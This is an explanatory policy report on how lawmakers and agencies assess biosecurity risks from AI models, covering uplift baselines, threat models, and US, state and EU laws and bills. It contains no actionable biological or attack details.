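# How policymakers assess biosecurity risks from AI models

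## What it means to assess the biosecurity risk of an AI model

Biosecurity is the prevention of the deliberate misuse of biological agents, materials or knowledge. Governments have worried about such misuse for decades, and the treaty that bans biological weapons dates from 1972. The main fear is that someone might recreate a known pathogen or make a new one. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the National Academies, the leading scientific advisory body in the United States, treats that fear as older than AI. Around 2023, legislators began to ask whether AI models increase the risk. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had become good at answering scientific questions, while other models could design proteins and stretches of DNA. A US bill introduced that year would have had the federal health department study the question.

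Assessing the biosecurity risk of an AI model means working out whether, and by how much, the model makes a deliberate biological attack more likely or a successful one more harmful. People who agree on all the facts about a model can still reach different answers because several of the terms used have more than one meaning.

### Biosecurity, biosafety and health security

Biosecurity is most often confused with biosafety and health security. Biosafety means preventing the accidental release of biological agents and accidental exposure to them. Health security is a society's capacity to prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies, whatever their cause.

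Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA sequences, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They then built the designs in a laboratory, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Someone assessing the biosecurity risk of such a model would ask whether a person who meant harm could use it to design viruses that infect people, who can get access to the model, and what its developers left out of the training data.

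A biosafety assessment considers the accidental harm that a well-intentioned laboratory could cause by building what a model proposes. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, points to a gap in the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health. The guidelines assume that a researcher chose each genetic change on purpose, and reviewers work out the necessary precautions from that choice. When a model generates the design, nobody has chosen the changes in that sense, and the guidelines don't make clear when a human expert should review them.

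A health security brief is broader still, covering whether anyone would notice an outbreak and whether vaccines and hospital beds would be ready. It also includes AI's potential benefits, since Pannu expects AI systems to help spot outbreaks in wastewater data and manage medical stockpiles. Assessments can therefore treat the same technology as a weapon risk, a supervision problem or a public good.

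Official definitions differ on whether biosecurity includes accidents. EU CBRN CoE (2024), a European Union initiative on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, puts unintentional release under biosafety and theft, misuse or intended release under biosecurity. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) is broader, and a passage quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments* covers both accidental and intentional unauthorised access. A legislature that borrowed the WHO definition would include some accidents in its assessment, perhaps unintentionally.

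### Two families of model

General-purpose models, mostly large language models, can do many kinds of tasks, such as explaining, planning, writing code and troubleshooting. Developers increasingly run them as agents, which break a goal into steps and carry them out using other software or even laboratory robots. Biological AI models learn from gene sequences, protein structures and similar data to predict or design biological molecules. Their users are usually scientists with a specific problem.

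The usual worry is that general-purpose models could make more people capable of doing harm, while biological AI models could let people who are already experts do worse harm. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) made an early version of this distinction, arguing that language models lower barriers and that biological design tools, used together with them, raise the ceiling of harm. Many of the more than 50 specialists at a Washington roundtable in June 2025 made a similar distinction. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the roundtable, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), calls the two dynamics diffusion and amplification.

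This division is too simple to base a law on, though it is useful as a first step. Experts use chatbots too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of the evidence, describes a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mainly help novices or mainly make skilled people more efficient. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Pannu observes that AI agents are also making specialist biology models usable by non-experts. An assessor who tests chatbots and biology models separately could miss what a person can do with both.

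The families also differ in which safeguards work for them. A chatbot can decline a request, but a DNA model takes in sequences and has no representation of what its user intends, so it cannot refuse in the same way. Chan and colleagues give this as the reason that most of the safety burden for DNA models falls on outside controls such as restricted access. Testing refusals is therefore useful for assessing a chatbot but almost no use for assessing a DNA model.

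### Uplift, and the baseline it needs

Suppose a chatbot explains a point of virology to someone with bad intentions. It has helped only if that person could not have got the same explanation, about as easily, from a textbook or a search engine. Specialists call the extra help uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measure it "relative to public tools alone", and they stress that a harmful-looking output is not enough to show it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

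A model's measured effect depends on the comparison group. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices complete a task with no help, 30 in 100 with the internet, and 34 in 100 with the internet and a model. The model group does 29 percentage points better than the group with no help, but the internet alone accounts for 25 of those points. Only the remaining 4 points are relevant to the model's risk. The way a gain is reported can also mislead, since a rise from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100 is both a fourfold increase and a gain of three percentage points.

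Evaluators have to construct an internet baseline. In the eight-week laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the comparison group used laptops and phones with firewalls that blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging apps to get help. This makes the baseline more limited than the real internet, because an actual attacker may ask other people for help. Such baselines are also getting harder to build. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that the "2023-level" internet some developers use as their baseline no longer quite exists, because search engines and web pages now contain AI features and content.

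The right baseline also depends on the decision being made. A government that wants to know how AI as a whole has changed biological risk needs to compare it with what people could do without AI. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may care more about what existing models can already do. If anyone can download a rival model that is nearly as good, the new release adds little risk, even if AI overall lets novices do far more than they could with a search engine.

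The field has no standard definition of "uplift." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes three uses of the word. The research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) reserves the word for harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that doesn't involve people. Gupta and colleagues want every study to state whom it concerns, what the baseline is, which kind of attack it covers, how graders score the results, and what result would count as material. They define a "non-expert" in biology as someone who has passed at least one relevant college-level course but has not finished a biology degree, which excludes most of the public.

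### Hazard, capability and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a pathogen in a freezer. A capability is something a model can do, as shown in tests. Risk is the likelihood and severity of actual harm. It depends on many things outside the model: who wants to cause harm, whether they can get the model and the materials, which safeguards are in place, and how well the authorities respond.

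A model kept on its developer's servers, behind accounts, monitoring and refusals, poses a different risk from an open-weight copy of the same model, which anyone can download and run privately. The two would get identical capability scores if tested with their safeguards off, but nobody can monitor or withdraw the downloaded copy. Chan and colleagues account for this in a rough ranking of biological AI capabilities, which weighs accessibility and potential consequences alongside capability itself. Protein design ranks as moderate but moves up when the user can also order synthetic DNA or works inside a trusted laboratory. They offer the ranking as a rule of thumb and have not validated it as a scoring system.

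A design that a model produces is only a prediction until someone makes and tests it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, cautions that such designs may not be viable and may pose no risk.

Capability is by far the easiest of the three to measure, so assessors tend to use it as a proxy for the other two. This is reasonable if the aim is early warning, because a model that cannot do a task cannot help anyone else do it. But readers are mistaken if they treat a test score as a forecast, because no test of a model can measure how many people want to carry out an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the step from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk as the main evidence gap.

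### Six questions for any mandate

An assessment mandate is a legal or executive instruction for a named body to assess a stated risk. Whoever drafts one must either answer six questions or leave them for others to answer later.

1. Which models? An executive order led to the National Academies' study, and the National Academies gave the committee a charge built around biological design tools and the data that train them, with chatbots off to one side. The testing done by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, had the opposite gap in late 2025. Pannu told Congress that it was examining language models with the leading companies, while biological models and automated laboratories had not had the same attention.

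2. Which harms? The same charge singled out transmissible threats that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic. Gupta and colleagues set their floor at 100 casualties and count toxins as biological weapons. A mass poisoning with a biological toxin would fall within their scope and outside the committee's focus.

3. By what method? The options run from expert judgement through written tests to trials with people and laboratory work. Chan and colleagues would measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, because a model may help with one and be useless for another.

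4. By whom? Developers have the best access to their own models, and they also have products to sell. When Pannu testified in December 2025, American companies could give their safety results to CAISI voluntarily, but no federal law required it.

5. How often? One participant in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and concerned models created in 2022. Pannu asked Congress to fund a review, at least every six months, of the list of "capabilities of concern", the abilities in a biological AI model that would call for closer scrutiny.

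6. With what consequence? An assessment can end as a published report that binds nobody, or it can trigger a duty. Pannu favours tying results to set precautions. If someone built a model that could design working viruses across the board, for instance, its developers might have to keep the code and weights private.

The answers constrain one another. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, so a mandate that covers all of them cannot also require a laboratory study of each. A body that must report every few months will struggle to run trials in which participants spend eight weeks in the laboratory. If a bad result can keep a product off the market, the evidence must be strong enough to withstand a challenge from the company, whereas an advisory report can rely on weaker evidence.

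### Why every assessment is indirect

Anyone assessing the risk of biological attacks by terrorists or lone individuals has only a handful of past cases to count, while fire insurers have thousands of fires. A background paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable cites a cult's poisoning campaign in 1984 and the anthrax letters of 2001, both of which happened long before chatbots. It adds that most other attempts failed because acquiring, growing and weaponising pathogens is hard.

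The record of biological attacks is too thin to show whether AI has changed the risk. As an illustration, if attacks occurred at random and on average once in twenty years, the probability of three years without an attack would be about 86 per cent. If AI doubled the rate, the probability would still be about 74 per cent. A few years without an attack are therefore very weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk.

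Assessors study substitutes for real attacks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they must guess which traits of a terrorist matter and find volunteers who share them. They replace the dangerous agent with a harmless one that may behave differently. They have days or weeks, while an attacker might have years, and they must choose between following the whole path loosely and studying one step closely. Planning exercises on paper avoid some of these problems, but many of the practitioners interviewed for STREAM doubted that such exercises resemble a real plot. Most evaluations also examine one tool at a time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the risk.

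Each kind of evidence therefore covers only part of the path from intention to harm. Written tests measure knowledge, while trials with volunteers can also measure whether people can do the laboratory work. Experiments on a model's designs show whether a molecule works, but not whether anyone with bad intentions could have made it. Combining this evidence takes judgement, because the overall risk is not simply the sum of the risks at each step. If AI makes planning easy but nearly everyone still fails at the laboratory work, the overall risk may hardly change. A trial in which novices fail at that work is reassuring about novices working alone, but much less so about a group that can recruit someone with the missing skill.

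## What laws, bills and executive policies ask for

Representatives Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) in the US House on 18 July 2023 as H.R. 4704. Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 2399, a day later. The bill tracker LegiScan shows no action on either version after referral to committee. The bill has a single operative clause, which is still worth reading closely because later drafters ran into the same difficulties.

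### The clause on ASPR

The Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response would have had to carry out risk assessments and "strategic initiatives or activities" on whether advances in AI "can be used intentionally or unintentionally" to develop "novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons, or chemical weapons". The Assistant Secretary heads ASPR, the part of the US health department that plans for health emergencies.

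"Whether AI can be used" is a loose question about capability. An official could quickly answer yes, since almost any research tool can contribute something to almost any biological project. The drafters did not mention likelihood, severity or the kind of person using the model, and they set no baseline, so the clause does not require a measure of uplift. A reluctant office could have complied without addressing any of these, though a conscientious one would have addressed them anyway.

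The word "unintentionally" could extend the bill to accidents, which would make it wider than its title. It would then cover a laboratory that built a harmless-looking design from a model and ended up with a dangerous virus, although that is a biosafety problem rather than a biosecurity one. The word fits badly with the rest of the list, because people develop weapons deliberately. It may instead refer to the developer's intentions, as when a chatbot built to help students also helps a poisoner. The first reading would lead to a study of laboratory practice, and the second to a study of misuse.

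"Novel" causes a similar problem. If it describes only "pathogens", the clause covers the recreation of a known virus. If it describes the whole list, an assessor could leave out known agents. The list also includes chemical weapons, which are outside biosecurity, perhaps because of the evidence the sponsors cite. The press release from Senator Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, cites two papers, one of which is about designing toxic chemicals. (The release dates that paper to 2019, but the journal published it in 2022.) The other describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students questioned chatbots about pandemic viruses. The release presents the exercise as showing that chatbots can help untrained people develop such viruses, but the students did no laboratory work and there was no comparison group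 using only the internet.

The clause names open-source models and large language models, but only as examples, and the bill does not define artificial intelligence. The clause therefore covers biological AI models without mentioning them. An office with too few biologists or computer scientists could easily have studied only chatbots and assumed that was enough.

Under the U.S. Code, the Assistant Secretary already has to work with the heads of intelligence, defence, homeland security and disease control to keep a current assessment of national security threats that could cause a public health emergency. The bill would have added the AI duty to this task. The Assistant Secretary could have assessed AI without a new law, so the bill's main effect would have been to make that assessment mandatory.

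The bill would have left the office more choice than its supporters suggested. Beyond its main duty, the office "may" do two things. One is to regularly monitor global catastrophic biological risks, which the drafters described as sudden, extraordinary loss of life together with lasting damage to governments, economies or security, without giving a figure. The other is to include a summary of the assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, which the health secretary sends to Congress. Budd's office told the public that the Assistant Secretary would "report to Congress", and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University, lists the summary as a requirement, but the text makes the summary optional. The Congressional Research Service's 2023 summary of the bill is more careful and gives the strategy only as an example of what the office might do.

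Even if the office had chosen to publish summaries, they would have appeared only every four years. The strategy has been due on that schedule since 2018, so if Congress had passed the bill in 2023, the first summary would have come in the 2026 edition and the next in 2030.

This clause is identical in the House and Senate bills, but its heading is "Regular assessment of emerging risks" in the House bill and "Assessment of emerging risks of artificial intelligence" in the Senate bill. A Senate draft on Budd's website has the House bill's heading and its garbled long title ("To require the Assistant Secretary ... shall conduct"), which suggests that someone tidied the Senate text shortly before its introduction and dropped "regular" in the process. This matters little because a heading creates no duty, but the only reference to frequency in either bill that looks binding is in the House heading.

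The bill makes clear that ASPR would do the assessing, but it leaves the other five questions that a mandate has to settle partly or wholly open. It names the harms but sets no threshold for their scale, and it covers every kind of model without specifying which ones matter. It sets no method, deadline or frequency, and it doesn't define the "strategic initiatives" that should follow a bad result, which could range from a working group to a stockpile.

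There is a case for leaving the test method out of the statute. In July 2023 hardly anyone had run a proper trial of a chatbot's effect on biological work, so a test written into law then would have been a bad one. Congress often leaves method to the agency for that reason. The same reasoning doesn't apply to requirements for deadlines and published results, which don't go out of date and let Congress hold the agency accountable.

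### From an assessment to a study and a strategy

On 20 July 2023 the Senate's health committee approved a large bill to renew the country's pandemic preparedness laws. Section 407 drew on the assessment bill, according to the Office of Senator Markey (2023), but gave the work to the National Academies instead. The health secretary would have had 45 days to seek a contract with the Academies for a study of the "vulnerabilities to health security" that AI presents. The Academies would have had two years to report to Congress, and the secretary another year to report on what the department had done in response.

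This version is much more specific. It has deadlines, named recipients and a list of contents, including each federal agency's role, the gaps between those roles, and recommendations. It also has a different scope, since the study would have covered AI's "use or misuse" in both developing and protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. As a health security brief, it would have included benefits such as better vaccines as well as the risk of more dangerous weapons.

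The committee gave up ongoing assessment. Its text called for a single two-year study and a single departmental report a year later, so the final findings would have arrived more than three years after enactment and covered models that nobody used any more. The assessment bill set no deadlines, but its duty was permanent. An ideal text would have combined that permanent duty with the committee's deadlines. Congress enacted neither text. AGORA marks both as defunct, and the pandemic title of the *Bipartisan Health Care Act* (2025), a later attempt to renew many of the same programmes, lists no AI assessment in its table of contents.

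Budd and Markey's companion bill, the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023), or S. 2346, would have given the health secretary 180 days to send Congress a strategy against the misuse of AI. The strategy had to set preparedness goals, with ways to measure success, and identify gaps in public health capabilities. At a minimum, it had to address the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. This minimum list omits chemical weapons, though the secretary could add other risks. The bill covers misuse but not accidents. Unlike the assessment bill, it takes its definition of artificial intelligence from an earlier defence act.

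The two bills do not refer to each other, although it would make sense for ASPR to assess the size of the risk before the secretary plans for it. The secretary would have had 180 days from enactment to produce the strategy, whether or not anyone had assessed the risk.

On 10 February 2025 the senators reintroduced only the strategy bill, now S. 501, with the same requirements. The Office of Senator Budd (2025) again cited the two papers and added a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had given instructions for a biological attack. By then the sponsors were treating the risk as settled and asking only for a plan. That plan depends on whether the danger comes from novices with chatbots or from trained scientists with design software, because the two call for different preparations. S. 501 leaves the secretary to decide this from whatever evidence is available.

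### The 2023 executive order and what outlasted it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, went further than these bills because it covered developers as well as agencies. Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training, security and red-teaming of their most powerful models. (In red-teaming, experts probe a model for harmful abilities or weak safeguards.) Until the government had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This criterion concerns barriers to entry, which makes it much closer to uplift than the "can be used" wording.

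The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold was meant to cover biological AI models, which are far smaller than chatbots. Evo 2, a DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, over 20 times the biological threshold but about 2% of the general one. Its developers released it in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

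The order also commissioned two studies. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI could be misused to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and how it could help counter them. It had to consult AI companies and outside evaluators, then tell the President which types of model were dangerous and whether to regulate them. The Defense Department had 120 days to contract with the National Academies for a study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks, how it could reduce them, and what this meant for the pathogen data the government holds or funds. The National Academies' *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* confirms that the department sponsored the study. The order also required the White House science office to write a framework for synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place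 them, before delivery.

Some specialists doubted that this was enough. In testimony to Congress, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* called for another rapid assessment, this time of whether the order as written would deal with the most severe biological risks or whether Congress needed to act soon. The request is unusual because it concerns the adequacy of the policy, and rather sensible because an assessor can often find an obvious gap in a rule without first settling how dangerous the models are.

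President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The work that survived was mostly already finished or under contract. Homeland Security had delivered its report in 2024, and the National Academies published theirs in March 2025. The government's AI testing institute, which the Commerce Department had set up alongside the order, kept working and became CAISI that June. The developers' reporting duty ended. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. A president can be fairly sure of getting a one-off study, but a continuing duty lasts only as long as the next president allows, unless Congress writes it into law.

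The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, including biological ones, in partnership with their developers, and that CAISI and the security agencies keep such evaluations up to date. The plan dropped the earlier compulsion, and companies did not have to take part. It was firmer on DNA synthesis, calling for every institution with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen properly, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises.

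### Why federal rules concentrate on materials

That difference in firmness persisted into 2026, when the White House issued two policies on biological research. Both relate to AI only indirectly.

The July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research replaced the Biden administration's rules on dangerous experiments. As the Congressional Research Service explains, it covers plans to create or modify a biological agent in a way that meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain of function, including when the idea came from computer work. The policy does not prohibit the computer work itself, such as developing a model that can design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved.

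Under the November 2026 policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must write the standards and test protocols. The screening and purchasing duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. In May 2025, Trump gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the earlier framework, but the replacement took 18 months.

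In Congress, S. 3741 also takes the materials route, which predates the current administration. Markey and Eshoo introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have required suppliers to screen orders, in the same week of July 2023 as their AI assessment bill. The pandemic bill also covered both areas, with the AI study in section 407 and, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)* summary, updated guidance on gene synthesis in section 405.

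Grant conditions are attractive partly for legal reasons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. The executive branch funds a great deal of biology and can attach conditions to its grants without asking Congress. These conditions have less influence on AI companies, which do not depend on grants from the health department.

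The better reason for screening is that policymakers don't have to wait for researchers to agree on how much AI raises the risk of an attack. Screening checks a design at the point where it becomes physical material, so it works wherever the design came from. It is worth having even if AI has changed nothing, because people could order dangerous sequences before chatbots existed.

But screening DNA orders cannot replace an assessment of models. The funding condition does not apply to private buyers who take no federal money, which is one reason a group of scientists and companies asked Congress in 2026 to make screening mandatory. Screening also cannot detect when a chatbot helps someone plan or work out why an experiment failed, because that advice leaves no trace in a DNA order. And the Congressional Research Service reports that, according to NIST, AI might design dangerous sequences that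 current screening tools would miss. To write a good test for screeners, NIST will therefore need to assess what biological AI models can produce.

### Bills before the 119th Congress

The Congressional Research Service wrote in mid-November 2026 that Congress had not enacted any legislation creating broad powers to regulate AI. It identified two Senate bills that would add to the assessment of biological risk.

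S. 4363 would have the government's next biodefence threat assessment examine the risks of engineering biology, meaning the redesign of cells and organisms for a purpose, and consider how to modernise the related laws and programmes. AI would come into such an assessment as one of the tools for this engineering. This has some merit because AI would be assessed alongside cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation, which affect the same risk, but it might get little attention in a long report.

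S. 3952 would have NIST write standards and evaluation tools for AI, mainly to support research and innovation. One provision would guard against what the Congressional Research Service calls "unintended use" of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and other threats. Although this resembles the 2023 wording, "unintentionally", it more naturally means use that the developer did not intend, including deliberate attacks by other people.

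By contrast, a third bill, S. 4069, would have NIST set definitions and standards to make biological datasets ready for training AI models. Better data lead to better medicines and, in some cases, to more worrying capabilities, so whoever writes those standards will be making biosecurity decisions even though the bill is about research.

S. 501, S. 3741 and the House's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) were still proposals in November. Any that have not passed when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the 120th.

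### State and European laws that reach developers

California has its own law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, including their capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which stronger safeguards apply. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use only internally, by default every three months.

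The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to come about in one of several listed ways. The one relevant to biosecurity is the model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

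California's legislators also wrote a baseline into the definition. Information that a model gives out does not count if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model). A developer may therefore cite textbooks and websites, but not a rival's chatbot. This baseline is stricter than one that includes existing models. It guards against developers justifying each new release by pointing to earlier ones, but it makes no allowance for a cautious new model that adds nothing to what downloadable models already provide.

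New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill set a different threshold of harm. A model had to cause or materially enable at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through means such as a biological weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

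The difference between 50 and 100 casualties matters less than it seems, because no test of a model can predict whether an attack would injure 60 people or 160. The figures distinguish a restaurant poisoning from an epidemic, but otherwise they mainly help a court decide, after the event, whether the law applied. An assessor working before the event has to determine which model capabilities could cause that many casualties, and neither legislature explained how to do so.

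The European Union's AI Act applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines without a casualty figure. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate such models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

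A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives the details. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to the Congressional Research Service, a governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 includes the same four, which suggests that the European list is shaping what American companies assess. The code's definition of the first risk covers "attacks or accidents", so it includes biosafety, as the 2023 bill does. The definition also covers both lowering barriers for malicious people and increasing the harm they cause.

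The code uses a different baseline from California's. A signatory may do less if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the full process. This spares companies from repeating costly studies for every minor release, but a mistake in assessing the first model carries over to every model compared with it.

These laws hardly apply to biological AI models. Evo 2 falls below the computing thresholds in both California and Europe, and it would probably not be covered even if it were larger. California's law covers models trained on broad data for general use. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose when it can generate language, or images or video from text, which a model that generates DNA does not do. Neither California nor Europe has an equivalent of Biden's threshold of 10²³ operations for sequence models.

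The table sets the main instruments against the six questions.

| Instrument and status | Which models? | Which harms? | By what method? | By whom? | How often? | With what consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2399 / H.R. 4704 (2023), lapsed | Any AI; open-source and language models as examples | Novel pathogens, viruses, biological and chemical weapons, deliberate or not | Not stated | ASPR | Not stated | Unspecified "strategic initiatives" |
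| Section 407 of the 2023 pandemic bill, lapsed | Any AI, including open-source | Threats to health security, plus protection from them | Expert study | National Academies | Once, within two years | Health department reports on its response |
| S. 2346 (2023), lapsed; S. 501 (2025), pending | Any AI, by statutory definition | Misuse; at least biological weapons and treatment-resistant microbes | None; a strategy, not an assessment | Health secretary | Once, within 180 days | Plan sent to Congress |
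| Executive Order 14110 (2023), revoked 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological sequence models | Serious security risks, including easier access to biological weapons | Red-teaming; two studies | Developers, Homeland Security, National Academies | Continuing reports; studies once | Information for government |
| Research policy (July 2026), in force | None directly | Dangerous gain of function | Review of planned experiments | Research funders and institutions | Per project | Restrictions on the experiment |
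| Synthesis screening policy (November 2026), issued | None directly | Misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA | Checks on sequences and customers | Certified suppliers, to NIST standards | Per order | Federally funded buyers must use certified suppliers |
| California SB 53, in force | General-purpose, over 10²⁶ operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Developer's own published framework | Developer | Each new model; internal use every three months by default | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
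| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The largest general-purpose models | 100 casualties or $1 billion as first passed; since amended towards California's text | Developer's own published framework | Developer | Continuing; incidents within 72 hours | Fines, with a state office overseeing |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | General-purpose, presumed over 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks, including biological attacks and accidents; no figure | Model evaluations, risk modelling and estimates | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Before release, then regular updates | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |

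Legislators have said least about how to assess the risk. Only the European code gives any detail, listing options that range from question sets and red-teaming to trials of human uplift. It can be this specific because a code is easier to revise than a statute. Signatories must also describe how a model could lead to harm and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. That estimate takes more than a test score, because someone must first set out who the attacker is, what they would need to do, and at which steps a model would make a difference.

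## Threat models, risk calculations and expert forecasts

A threat model sets out who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI could change the outcome. It requires no laboratory or volunteers, and it should come before any experiment, because a test result means little unless it is tied to a specific part of an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the research, argues that a confident assessment of the risk needs both a sound threat model and a robust way of testing it. It found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods.

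### Dividing an attack into stages

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) begins by choosing an actor, a target and a means of attack. The actors range from a novice with basic science training to a state weapons programme. The paper then splits the path to harm into stages, adapting a scheme that OpenAI uses. Broadly, an attacker has to form a plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, prepare the result for use and carry out the attack, all while avoiding detection.

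How an assessor divides a threat model into stages affects which tests seem relevant. If the model has one broad stage for "making the agent", a high score on a written quiz about laboratory problems looks like evidence about the whole stage, but if the model separates knowing what to do from being able to do it, the same score is evidence only about the knowledge. Anterola and colleagues sorted the available tests by stage and found that most concerned planning and laboratory knowledge. The field has no agreed tests for preparation and release, the stages they think have the gravest potential consequences.

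The choice of actor matters just as much. Someone who already works in a suitable laboratory can easily get materials, so a chatbot's help with that stage is almost irrelevant. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to make more practical use of information than lone actors do, because their members can pool skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a small improvement to a large programme could still matter a great deal. An agency that models only the lone novice, as is usual, will get a fairly clear answer about only a small part of the risk.

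### The expected-harm formula

For each way of attacking, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm per year as:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt gets through every stage and succeeds, and h is the average harm from a successful attack, measured in casualties for biology. AI could raise any of the three, since more people might try, a larger share of attempts might succeed, or a successful attack might do more harm.

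AI's contribution is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it, added up over all the ways of attacking:

ΔE[H] = Σ (E[H] with AI − E[H] without AI)

The formula has the same baseline problem as any measure of uplift, because someone has to decide what "without AI" means. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm with AI by a factor for how the developer releases the model. They set this factor at 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for open weights.

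Most of the argument about AI concerns P, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. In an invented example, an attack has five independent stages and the attacker has a 0.3 chance of getting through each, so P is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243 (about 1 in 400). If a model doubles the attacker's chances at two of the stages, P quadruples to 0.6² × 0.3³, or 0.00972. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 casualties per success, expected harm would rise from about 24 casualties a year to about 97. No single year would match these averages, because even with AI's help about 91 years in every 100 would have no successful attack, and the rest would have at least 1,000 casualties.

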